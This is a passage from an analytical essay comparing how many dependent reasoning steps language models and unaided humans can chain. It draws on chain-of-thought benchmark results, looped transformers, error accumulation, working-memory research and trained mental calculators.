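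This version of squaring is easier than the cryptographers' puzzle, because anyone who knows that the modulus is prime can shorten the calculation. So the failures without written steps show that the problem is hard for small transformers to learn, but they don't prove that it has no parallel solution.

### When writing helps a trained model

Kurtulush measured the effect on ordinary tests. Three open models answered each question twice. The first time, they had room for little more than the answer (32 tokens on most tests). The second time, they could reason in up to 2,048 tokens. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at once and then with a chain of thought:

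| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23 → 91 | 14 → 74 | 40 → 94 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17 → 84 | 5 → 63 | 32 → 87 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 74 → 79 | 69 → 71 | 82 → 84 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 91 → 91 | 82 → 86 | 95 → 95 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 74 → 46 | 52 → 61 | 62 → 85 |

In school mathematics, going from the 7 to the 32 billion parameter Qwen model raised the score for answering immediately by 17 points. Letting the smaller model write before answering raised its score by 68 points, putting it far ahead of the larger model answering immediately. The larger model also has more than twice as many layers, so even the 17-point gain may not come from width.

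The benefit of a chain of thought grew with the number of steps. When Qwen-2.5-32B answered at once, it solved 54% of the school problems that take one calculation, 18% of those that take four to six, and 7% of those that take seven or more, though the last group had only 14 problems. With a chain of thought, it solved more than 90% in every group. Kurtulush repeated the test with new names and numbers, and the gap between the two methods stayed at about 60 to 65 points, so the models weren't just reproducing memorised solutions.

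On the exam and science questions, writing made almost no difference. Most of these questions ask for a fact, and a model that has stored the fact can retrieve it in one pass. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data. Kurtulush had wrongly predicted that writing would hurt performance on such questions.

Explaining first made the results worse in one case, the smallest model's programs, and Kurtulush doesn't say why. The comparison is also less strict for programming, because a program doesn't fit in 32 tokens, so models had 256 even when answering "at once".

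The experiment can't separate the effect of serial steps from that of total computation, because a model that writes 500 tokens does more serial steps and far more arithmetic. A run with filler tokens would have helped to tell the two apart. But Li and colleagues' second group and the rise with the number of calculations both suggest that the order of the steps accounts for much of the gain in mathematics.

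### Two trends

The horizons of models that use written steps have grown faster than those of models that answer at once, as expected if written steps matter this much. METR tests models that reason in writing and can also use tools, such as by running programs they write. In its January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, the 50% horizon rises from about 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. (METR later made a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.) The horizon therefore doubled more than six times in under three years. At Ward and colleagues' doubling time of 373 days, the horizon for answers given at once would double fewer than three times over the same period.

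METR's doubling time depends heavily on the years used to fit the trend. It is 196 days from 2019, 131 from 2023, and 89 from 2024. It also depends on the tasks. On METR's previous set, the figure from 2023 was 165 days. METR's 89-day figure comes from a trend over two years and Ward and colleagues' 373-day figure from one over seven, so comparing them would not show that writing is more than four times as fast.

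The top of METR's scale is uncertain too. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes. The revised set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Ward and colleagues compared their trend with an earlier METR figure of 182 days and found that the two trends diverge after GPT-4. They conclude that most of the gains in ability since then have come from written reasoning, which takes many passes, rather than from more reasoning in a single pass.

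The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison alone can't establish it. The two sets of tasks differ, since METR's come only from software and research. METR's models can also use a computer for calculations, so some of their steps happen outside the network. And a better single pass also improves a written chain, because the chain consists of single passes. A model that makes half as many mistakes per step can work for longer before one of them ruins the result. This would count as a longer horizon in METR's measure, even if the model had learned nothing new about reasoning in writing.

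### Loops inside the network

A model can also repeat its layers without writing anything, as Saunshi and colleagues' looped models did. Each loop passes on the whole list of numbers at each position, not just a token, so the model doesn't have to put intermediate results into words.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two such models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and runs them four times for each token. It therefore goes through 96 layers in sequence, as GPT-3 does, with less than a hundredth of the parameters. Here are its scores next to those of two ordinary models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family:

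| Test | Qwen3 1.7B | Ouro 1.4B, four loops | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.5 | 67.4 | 73.2 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 53.5 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 70.3 | 78.9 | 72.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 25.8 | 82.4 | 59.6 |

Ouro beats the ordinary model of similar size on all four tests, and it matches or beats the 4-billion-parameter model on all but the exam questions, which depend most on stored knowledge. In separate controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that a model stores about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter whether or not it loops. The looped models were better at combining facts, which fits the explanation that chained recall fails because facts are stored in the wrong layers.

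The margins probably overstate the effect of looping. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro on a different mix of text from Qwen3's, with much more mathematics and many questions with worked solutions in the later stages. Much of the 23-point lead over the 4-billion-parameter model in competition mathematics may come from that training data.

The comparison also counts only parameters. Running 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much arithmetic as running 5.6 billion once, so Ouro saves memory compared with Qwen3 4B but not computation. After further training to reason in writing, the larger Ouro (2.6 billion parameters) did slightly better than Qwen3 8B on a set of olympiad problems, 76.4% against 75.3%. But on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 50.3% against Qwen3 8B's 66.7%. Perhaps loops add less once both models can write out any number of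 reasoning steps.

Ouro can also stop early. After each loop, a small extra part of the network estimates the probability that the model should stop there. If the estimates after the first three loops are 10%, 30% and 50%, the chance that the model should have stopped by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 68.5%. With the threshold at 50%, the model stops after the third loop. Zhu and colleagues trained this part to let the model continue when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction. The number of steps can therefore depend on how hard the token is, unlike in an ordinary forward pass.

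Ouro normally uses at most four loops. Zhu and colleagues started with eight but cut the number to four because training became unstable. The instability probably arose because small disturbances grew with each pass through the same layers. Four loops through 24 layers add many steps to the processing of a single token, but a written chain of thought can add thousands of passes through the model.

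How much is a loop worth compared with separate layers? Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models to find out. In their main experiment, every model ran 20 layers per token. Four of the layers ran once, and the other 16 steps came from 16 separate layers, or from 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times, or 2 run eight times. At the same width, these models all do about the same arithmetic per token but have very different numbers of parameters. For a model that repeats a block r times, the results fit the formula

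effective parameters = parameters used once + r^0.46 × parameters in the repeated block.

A looped model's effective parameter count is the size of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well when trained on the same amount of text. The exponent would be 1 if loops were as good as separate layers, and 0 if they were useless. At 0.46, a block run four times is worth about 1.9 separate blocks, and a block run eight times is worth about 2.6. For example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions predicts text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

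So for a fixed amount of computation, separate layers give better predictions than loops, though a developer short of memory may prefer loops. The exponent also depends on how the model is designed and trained. Adding a second channel to carry information between loops raised it to 0.65. Sending the learning signal back through only the last few loops, a common way to save computation in training, lowered it to 0.38.

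These figures are for predicting text, but Saunshi and colleagues found that loops help reasoning more than prediction. Schwethelm and colleagues couldn't confirm this. On math word problems and simple reasoning exercises, their looped and ordinary models differed no more than repeated runs of the same model would. Their models may have been too small to show a difference, and the researchers leave the question open.

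### Errors over a long chain

Once a model can take as many steps as it wants, the number of steps stops being the main limit, and their reliability matters more. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one mistake spoils the result, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The chance of success falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% |
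|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 |

In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to calculate how long a chain of steps a model can complete at a given accuracy per step. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% can carry out chains ten times as long, even though it gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps and its progress seems to have stalled. Size could therefore matter a great deal even for a model that iterates freely, if larger models make fewer mistakes per step.

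To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. At each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 41 and "river" is −17, then "apple, river, apple" should produce the totals 41, 24 and 65.

Sinha and colleagues gave the task to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and had them write each new total without any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first total right almost every time. But the larger models stayed correct for many more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking as size increased. Extra knowledge can't explain this, because everything the models needed was in the prompt. Perhaps a larger network computes the same thing in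 several places at once, so that one error matters less. But when the researchers imitated this by combining several answers from a smaller model, they didn't get the same improvement.

Even the best of these models, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Under the formula, that would imply about 95% accuracy per step, although its accuracy on the first step was nearly perfect. The formula assumes every step is equally reliable, but the model's later steps were less accurate.

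Accuracy could fall because the text gets longer with every turn, which makes the right numbers harder to find, or because the model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the text to contain different numbers of errors, from none to many, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. It did less harm to larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more new errors every model made, including the largest. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong totals probably continues with another wrong total.

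So errors aren't independent. Greater size didn't fix this, but training models to reason in writing before each answer did. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in reasoning mode were as accurate with a history of only wrong answers as with a correct history. This may be because their reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers. Hiding the earlier turns from ordinary models also reduced the problem, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve it.

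Sinha and colleagues also measured the longest list of words, given all at once, that models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, couldn't add more than six words. This is probably not because they have too few layers, since Saunshi and colleagues' 12-layer model learned to add 32 numbers at once. The large models had evidently not learned to add longer lists in this form.

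With written reasoning, the 2025 models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 managed over 100, 120, 384, 432 and 2,176 steps, respectively. If errors were independent, 80% success would require 99.8% accuracy per step over 120 steps and 99.99% over 2,176. An improvement of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would then let a model add 18 times as many numbers. It is unknown how much of the difference between these models comes from size.

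The formula can also underestimate reliability, because it treats every mistake as final. Suppose a model gets 99% of its steps right, but rechecks its work and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they spread. It then behaves like a model with 99.9% accuracy per step, and its halfway point moves from 69 steps to 693 with no extra parameters. The checking takes more tokens, so the model is using repeated computation to gain some of the reliability that might otherwise have required a larger model.

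## How many steps an unaided person can chain

Most people can count down from 100 in threes, so people can repeat an operation on its own result. It is less clear how many steps they can do without paper, and sceptics who contrast people with language models have mostly assumed the answer. Experiments and the feats of trained mental calculators suggest that a person can continue for a long time if each step leaves only one or two things to remember. Most people fail after a handful of steps when they must remember a growing number of intermediate results.

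### The hundred-step constraint

In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that a brain can perform few steps one after another during a quick reaction. Feldman (1986) explains in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that people react within a few hundred milliseconds in a wide range of tasks, which is only about 100 times as long as one neuron takes to switch. If a neuron takes 3 milliseconds and a person recognises a dog in 300, the recognition can involve a chain of at most about 100 neurons acting in sequence.

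According to *Computing with structured connectionist networks*, the best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for problems of vision and language, and still handled them less generally than people do. The brain makes up for its few steps by having many neurons work in parallel. Feldman counts about 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 connections each. He estimates that a neuron firing 100 times a second transmits only about five bits, enough to pick out a letter of the alphabet. He concludes that neurons are far too slow for the brain to work like an ordinary computer, which looks up instructions and carries them out one at a time.

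The constraint applies to reactions that take less than a second, so it doesn't settle what someone can do in ten minutes.

### Two hundred neurons

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Taylor Lunt (2025) predicted that language models would stop improving, partly because they are too wide for their depth. GPT-3 has 96 layers but is 49,152 units across at its widest point. Lunt thinks that in one pass it might complete "23 + 15 =", but couldn't give the number of steps the Collatz procedure takes to get from 27 to 1 unless it had memorised the answer. The procedure halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats. Starting from 27, it gives 82, 41, 124, 62, 31 and so on, reaching 1 after 111 steps.

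A commenter called joseph_c was not convinced, because the human brain is much wider than GPT-3 and possibly shallower. A conscious reaction takes about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron takes about 1 millisecond to influence its neighbours, so a reaction can involve at most 200 neurons in sequence. The estimate is probably generous. According to Scientific American's *How Nerve Cells Communicate*, a neuron's output fibre can carry up to several hundred spikes a second but usually carries only a few.

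Lunt replied that people probably don't think deeply in a 200-millisecond reaction. Lunt later added that 200 neurons in a network where signals can travel in any direction amount to more depth than 200 forward-only steps, and that sustained thought sends signals through far more neurons over a longer time.

joseph_c's figure is a limit on one reaction, and people do think for longer than that. But the extra time doesn't show that they build a longer chain of results in their heads. Lunt mentions stand-up comedians, who spend hours writing every day to produce about an hour of clever jokes a year. That is sustained thought, but writing gives them an external aid.

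It also isn't clear that one neuron should count as one layer. The forum post *biological computing underhang* estimates that about 14 simple network layers could imitate a single area of the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, and counts 192 such layers in GPT-3. By that count, a signal that crosses 14 areas goes through about as many layers as one pass of GPT-3. If each neuron counts as one layer instead, the same signal goes through far fewer.

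Lunt also asked readers to imagine solving a hard problem while losing all memory of it every ten seconds, except for one word written down each time. Another commenter replied that this would be awful at first, but that after years of practice with text on an implanted display, a person would learn to think in the text. The commenter expected that person to do much better than at the start, though still worse than an ordinary person. The comparison depends on how much an ordinary person remembers from one ten-second interval to the next, which psychologists have measured for some kinds of material.

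### Ten minutes of thought

The number of steps in ten minutes depends almost entirely on what counts as a step:

| Step | Time per step | Steps in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron influences the next (joseph_c's figure) | 1 millisecond | 600,000 |
| One neuron switches (Feldman's rule, at 300 milliseconds per reaction) | 3 milliseconds | 200,000 |
| Activity in the cortex changes noticeably | 100 milliseconds | 6,000 |
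| A person does an easy sum | 1 second | 600 |
| A person does a Collatz step with a three- or four-digit number | 5 seconds | 120 |

The last two times are rough assumptions, and people differ a great deal. Still, whichever of the first two rows one uses, there are at least several hundred times as many neural steps as deliberate ones. In ten minutes, the same person may take hundreds of thousands of neural steps and a hundred deliberate ones.

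The neural count is an upper limit on how long a chain of causes can be, but it doesn't measure how many results a person has built on earlier ones. When someone keeps a telephone number in mind for ten minutes, signals may go round the same circuits thousands of times, but they produce no new result.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses take in at least a billion. At that rate, ten minutes of behaviour conveys about 6,000 bits. They consider it an open question why the brain needs billions of neurons for so little output, and why people can think about only one thing at a time.

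At five seconds a step, the 111 Collatz steps from 27 would take a little over nine minutes. Neurons are fast enough for a person to do this, but the person might make a mistake before reaching 1.

### Recurrence in vision

The brain has recurrent connections, which run backwards and sideways as well as forwards, so a later stage can influence an earlier one. People recognise objects so quickly that one could suspect the backward connections play no part.

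Kar and colleagues tested this in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical…* (2019) by looking for pictures that primates recognise easily but a network without recurrence does not. They used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, many of them cluttered, distorted or partly hidden. After seeing an image for a tenth of a second, the participants, 88 people and two monkeys, chose which of two objects had been in it. AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose signals run only forwards, did the same task. The monkeys clearly beat AlexNet on 266 of the images and did about as well as it on 149 others.

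The researchers then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects. For every 10 milliseconds of activity, they checked whether a simple formula could identify the object as accurately as the monkeys did. This became possible after about 115 milliseconds for the easy images and 145 for the difficult ones. The neurons began responding to both kinds at the same time, so the difficult images apparently needed about 30 milliseconds more processing. People also took 25 milliseconds longer to answer for the difficult images.

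The delay fits recurrence but doesn't prove it. Forward-only networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' early responses but less than a fifth in the later ones. Networks with recurrence did better on the later responses, but so did forward-only networks with many more layers. Kar and colleagues infer that added layers and recurrence can serve equivalent functions, a point also raised in the comments on Byrnes's 2020 post. Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* describes a follow-up experiment in which part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex helped with rapid recognition.

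This kind of recurrence is brief. Thirty milliseconds is enough time for at most 30 neurons to fire in sequence, by joseph_c's estimate. That is enough to sort out a cluttered picture, but it is little evidence of whether a person can do a long calculation in their head.

### Chaining two operations

Deliberate thought consists of steps that a person can name, and psychologists have studied the shortest possible chain, which has two steps. In *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, Sackur and Dehaene (2009) showed people a digit and had them add or subtract 2, then judge whether the result was larger or smaller than 5.

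Suppose the digit is 4 and the instruction is to add 2. The result is 6, which is larger than 5, so the answer is "larger". In these experiments, people seemed to begin the comparison before they had finished the addition, rather than working strictly in sequence. They would therefore first compare the 4 on the screen with 5, which points to "smaller", and have to overcome this.

Some of the digits appeared too briefly for people to see them consciously. People could still do either operation alone on these digits, but they could not chain the two. Sackur and Dehaene describe chaining as slow, effortful, imperfect and dependent on conscious control. *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations* (Fan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) compared pairs of quick tasks in which the second needed the result of the first with pairs in which it didn't. Passing the result on added time beyond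 the usual delay from doing two tasks in a row and made reaction times more variable.

This evidence is relevant to Lunt's argument because Lunt thinks clever ideas come from unconscious thinking that explores many combinations, perhaps in parallel. Lunt considers even complicated arithmetic shallow thinking. If unconscious processing can't chain two simple operations, it seems unlikely to carry out long chains of dependent steps. But a digit shown too briefly to be noticed leaves only a weak trace, while someone may think about a business idea for weeks, so the experiment doesn't show what unconscious thinking can do with more time.

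It is still uncertain why the brain, whose neurons work in parallel, makes only one deliberate decision at a time. *The Bottleneck of Central Processing* (2005) describes a proposal by Mariano Sigman and Stanislas Dehaene that the delay arises in the middle of a task, between taking in what is on the screen and making the movement, at a stage that tasks have to pass through one at a time. *The Brain's Router* describes a possible mechanism. In its simulated network, all the links from senses to actions go through a shared set of routing neurons. This lets the network switch between a vast number of tasks without giving conflicting responses, but the tasks have to queue for the router. The simulation shows that a shared router would be enough to cause the queue, though the real brain may have other causes.

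### What working memory holds

A person working without paper has to keep the result of each step in working memory, the small store for things currently in mind.

George Miller pointed out in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) that people can repeat back about seven digits or other items after hearing them once. What counts as an item depends on what the person knows. The string 101000111 has nine digits, but someone who has learned to read each group of three as a single number can remember it as 5, 0, 7. Miller called these familiar groups chunks, and he reported that a colleague who practised such a code managed to repeat about 40 ones and zeros.

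Nelson Cowan, in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), argued that seven items is too high an estimate of short-term memory capacity. People reach seven partly by grouping items and silently repeating them. When an experiment prevents both, most adults hold only three to five chunks.

Even an easy exercise makes heavy use of this store. *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* breaks down the task of adding 2 to each of the digits 6, 3, 9 and 4. The person keeps the four digits in mind by silently repeating them, picks out the 6, recalls that six plus two is eight, and says "eight". The person must then recall the four digits before going on to the 3. That makes about four memory operations for each digit, or about sixteen for the four sums, and the person must also remember the instruction and their place in the list. The breakdown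 comes from a computer model, so real people may do it differently.

A chain of steps doesn't take much memory if each result replaces the previous one. In the five-cup game, a person who hears the swaps read out only has to remember where the ball is now. A thousand swaps would be tedious, but the last would take no more memory than the first. Following all five cups is much harder, because the person has to remember five positions and each swap changes two of them.

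### Clauses inside clauses

Some tasks require a person to put one thing on hold while starting another. Sentences with clauses in the middle are the most studied example:

- The book that the girl read was long.
- The book that the girl whom the teacher praised read was long.
- The book that the girl whom the teacher whom the parents liked praised read was long.

Readers of the last sentence have to remember four subjects until they reach the verbs, and most lose track. Each level of nesting uses the same grammatical rule, and grammar books set no limit on how often one can apply it. Linguists have therefore often treated human language as allowing unlimited nesting, with memory as a separate limit on how much of it people can use.

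In *Constraints on Multiple Center-Embedding of Clauses* (2007), Fred Karlsson analysed 119 examples of at least two levels of such nesting, taken from real writing and speech in seven European languages, including English, Finnish and Latin. He found at most three levels in writing, and even two were practically absent from speech. He found no real examples of the pattern in the second sentence above, where both inner clauses put their object first.

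Karlsson's count measures what people choose to produce, which may be less than they could manage, because considerate writers avoid sentences that readers would have to untangle. Readers with a pencil can also work out more deeply nested sentences. Still, the maximum of three is close to the few chunks that Cowan found by quite different methods, so limited memory is a plausible reason for it.

The difficulty disappears when each clause is complete before the next begins. "This is the dog that chased the cat that killed the rat that ate the malt" also contains three inner clauses, but a child can follow it and could add several more. Both sentences repeat a rule, so the number of repetitions can't explain why the nested one is so much harder.

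### Mental arithmetic

Mental arithmetic fails in a similar way. In *The Role of Short-Term Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic* (1978), Graham Hitch had people add spoken multi-digit numbers. They broke each problem into small sums, such as adding the units and then the tens. But they tended to forget original digits and interim results that they didn't use immediately, which caused errors.

To multiply 47 by 38 mentally, most people would work out 47 × 30 = 1,410, then 47 × 8 = 376, and add the two to get 1,786. Each part is easy, but they have to remember the 1,410 while multiplying by 8. With two four-digit numbers, the school method takes 16 small multiplications and produces four rows of up to five digits each. The whole calculation may take fewer than 50 elementary steps, but nobody with an ordinary memory can keep 20 digits in mind while calculating.

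So a chain of 50 steps can be far harder than the 111 steps of the Collatz example, where the person only needs to remember the current number and a count. Whether a person can complete a chain depends less on its length than on the most they have to keep in mind at any one time.

Even repeated subtraction occupies people enough that psychologists use it to interfere with other mental work. In *Recursion beyond language*, participants repeatedly subtract 3 while doing an exercise on nested visual patterns. They have to keep replacing one total with the next, so the subtraction competes for whatever resources the main exercise needs.

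### Trained calculators

Some people do much longer calculations in their heads, which is the strongest evidence against any claim that the brain can't chain more than a few operations.

Rüdiger Gamm, a German mental calculator who trained for hours a day as an adult, can divide one prime number by another and give the answer to 60 decimal places. Long division is iterative, because each step starts from the remainder of the last. To divide 20 by 61, one multiplies 20 by 10 and finds that 61 goes into 200 three times, leaving 17. Then 61 goes into 170 twice, leaving 48, and so on. The decimals begin 0.327 and repeat only after 60 places. Gamm no longer needs a digit once he has spoken it, so he has to keep only one small remainder in mind through the 60 steps.

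*Mental Calculation in a Prodigy* (2001), by Mauro Pesenti and colleagues, compared scans of Gamm's brain with those of six people without such training. Gamm used the same areas as the others, plus some that usually serve long-term memory. The researchers think he stores intermediate results there, where they take up no room in working memory. The study covers only one prodigy, and a scan can't show what an area was storing, but the explanation fits other evidence.

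In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student with an ordinary memory to repeat digits. After about 230 hours of practice over more than a year and a half, he could repeat 79 digits, up from 7. He was a keen runner, and he remembered many groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. Practice had given him a way to store digits in long-term memory, but it hadn't enlarged his working memory.

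People who use a mental abacus first learn to calculate on a real one, then to move imagined beads. At a contest in Japan in 2012, according to the journalist Alex Bellos, Takeo Sasano correctly added 15 three-digit numbers that flashed by in 1.7 seconds. In *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus* (2012), Michael Frank and David Barner studied children in India who had learned the method. The children seemed to remember each column of beads as a unit, and they were limited to three or four columns, which is close to the ordinary limit of visual memory. Talking interfered with their calculations less than with other people's because they weren't keeping the numbers in words.

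Abacus training doesn't seem to improve memory in general. In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format* (2016), Barner and colleagues randomly assigned 204 schoolchildren to three years of abacus lessons or other mathematics lessons. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but their working memory did not improve. Children who started with better spatial memory got more out of the lessons.

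Calculators can also choose methods that leave less to remember. Here is another way to do 47 × 38, with both numbers in view:

- Units: 7 × 8 = 56. Write 6 and carry 5.
- Tens: 4 × 8 + 7 × 3 + 5 = 58. Write 8 and carry 5.
- Hundreds: 4 × 3 + 5 = 17. Write 17.

The answer is again 1,786, but the person only has to keep a running total in mind. Competitors at the Mental Calculation World Cup multiply two eight-digit numbers, which takes 64 small multiplications by this kind of method. They do have some aids, since they can see the numbers throughout and write down the answer, but they aren't allowed to write down interim results.

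Blindfold chess players keep track of a game from the spoken moves alone. In 2016, Timur Gareyev played 48 games at once this way over about 20 hours and won 35 of them. If the games averaged only 20 moves by each side, he had to update the positions in his head about 1,900 times, without paper, while also choosing good moves.

This is the longest chain among these examples, but its steps aren't arbitrary. In *Aspects of Skilled Imagery in Blindfold Chess* (1991), Pertti Saariluoma read games aloud to players who couldn't see a board. Masters followed real games almost without error, but did worse when the moves were legal but random. In a real game the pieces stand in familiar groups, so a master has fewer chunks to remember. The groups also help players repair mistakes. If a player forgets where a bishop is, the opening and the recent plans leave only a few likely squares, and an impossible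 move shows that the remembered position is wrong.

### Why a chain ends

Limited storage comes closest to a fixed cap. A task fails if it requires a person to hold more unfinished items in mind than they can, however much time they take. People can raise this cap by learning to group items into better chunks or by using long-term memory. The cap applies to the number of items held at once rather than the number of steps, so a task that leaves only one result to remember at a time stays within it however many steps it takes.

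Errors limit such a task by making the result less likely to be right with each step, not by making the person unable to continue. They build up as they do in a model's written chain. A person who gets each Collatz step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake has about a 33% chance of completing all 111 steps from 27 correctly. They can start again and compare the results, which takes more time but no extra memory beyond the first answer.

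These errors happen partly because old totals resemble the new one and interfere with it, as the digit on the screen interfered with the sum in Sackur and Dehaene's experiment. They also happen because unused results fade over time and people get tired or distracted. Practice helps with both problems by making each step faster and more automatic, so that people have less time to forget and need less attention. This is probably why mental-abacus users can add so many numbers even though their memory is otherwise ordinary.

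The post *biological computing underhang* argues for a harder limit. It claims that the cortex can do only a certain number of inferential steps in each cycle of signals between it and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and that this number determines which kinds of reasoning people can do at all. A limit per cycle is plausible and resembles the hundred-step constraint, but each new cycle can start from what the last one left in memory. The limit would therefore rule out a kind of reasoning only if no one could break that reasoning into smaller pieces whose results fit in memory. Gamm's divisions, with their 60 steps, can be broken up in this way.

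No brain can iterate without limit, because its memory is finite. A person who keeps only a four-digit number in mind has 10,000 possible numbers to hold. If they repeatedly apply the same fixed rule, with no new input, some number must recur within 10,000 steps, after which the chain repeats. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has the same limit. Long-term memory enormously extends the chain a person could complete in principle, but fatigue and mistakes would end it long before the brain ran out of new states.

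## What human limits prove about language models

Nobody can keep a calculation going in their head forever, yet people are the standard example of general intelligence. The commenters who pointed out under Byrnes's essay that people are poor at long mental computations had the beginnings of an argument that language models don't need unlimited iteration either. In full, it goes like this:

1. People are generally intelligent.
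2. Unaided people cannot iterate without limit.
3. So general intelligence does not require unlimited iteration.
4. So a language model that cannot iterate without limit may still be generally intelligent.

Statement 3 follows from the first two if "people" means the same thing in both, which is less certain than it looks. One generally intelligent being with limited iteration is enough to show that general intelligence doesn't require unlimited iteration, just as one flightless bird is enough to show that an animal can be a bird without flying. Statement 4 also follows, because it removes only one reason for ruling a model out and leaves any others in place.

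Because human thought has limits, a model doesn't need unlimited iteration to match it, but a single forward pass may still be too little. Anyone who claims that a model can match a person in one pass has to show that its fixed number of layers is enough, and the limits of human thought are not evidence of that.

### Every machine is finite

Unaided people can't iterate without limit, but neither can a laptop, whose memory is also finite, and nobody concludes that laptops can't really compute. A sceptic who demands unlimited iteration is applying a standard that no physical system meets, and the laptop example is enough to refute it without evidence from psychology.

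A more careful sceptic would ask how many dependent steps a system can take and whether it can take more when a problem is harder:

| System | Steps in sequence before it answers | More steps for a harder problem? | What it keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 answering at once | 96 layers | No | Nothing |
| GPT-3 writing 1,000 tokens first | Up to 96,000 layers | Yes, until the text reaches its maximum length | The text |
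| Person thinking for ten minutes without paper | About 600 easy sums, at one a second | Yes, though errors and tiredness build up | Some of what they worked out |
| Laptop | Billions of operations a second | Yes | Whatever it saves |

We can't rank the systems by their step counts, because a layer and a sum are different kinds of step. The next column is easier to compare, and in it only the model that answers immediately differs from the others.

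The argument from human limits is least useful to those who think size alone is enough. They need to defend the model that answers at once, which lacks the loop that even a person without paper has. The argument works better for a model with a chain of thought, but that model already has a loop.

### Building on an insight

People also remember some of what they work out. Byrnes worried in his essay that a model rereading its own text might need 30 layers just to recover an idea. A commenter asked whether our brains have to do something similar with working memory. Byrnes agreed that they do, and wrote that people need to take an insight into their permanent memory before they can build on it effectively. A model would likewise have to move its insights from the temporary numbers of a forward pass into its parameters.

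He sketched how this might work with a future model, GPT-N, though he called the idea "just brainstorming". The model would produce a faint hint of an insight. A person who understands the insight would write 20 example paragraphs that rely on it, train the model further on them, and then try to get the next insight from the model.

With this answer, he gives up part of his original objection, because if people also have to recover ideas from a small temporary store, needing to do so doesn't set models apart. People still differ from models in that they learn while they think. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram draws the same distinction between brains, which mix learning with thinking, and current language models, which learn first and think later.

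The evidence on people supports Byrnes, because the student who learned to repeat 79 digits did it by storing them in long-term memory. It is less clear that models need to do the same. A person can hold only a few chunks in mind, but a model can reread a very long text exactly. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) lists a maximum of 400,000 tokens for GPT-5 Pro and about a million for Gemini 3 Pro.

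Models can sometimes use a new idea better when it is in the prompt than when it is in the parameters. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two invented facts when both were in the prompt, but not when training had stored each fact separately in the parameters. However, each fact was a short sentence, while the text for Byrnes's invention, with its 500 insights, would have to convey whole new concepts.

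If Byrnes is right that models fall short because they don't learn as they go, pointing out that human iteration has limits does not rebut his argument.

### Pencil and paper

The argument's first premise is that people are generally intelligent, and its second is that they can't do certain things unaided. But the usual evidence of human intelligence includes proofs, aircraft and legal systems, which people produced with paper, books and computers. The argument fails if "people" means people with these tools in the first premise and people without them in the second.

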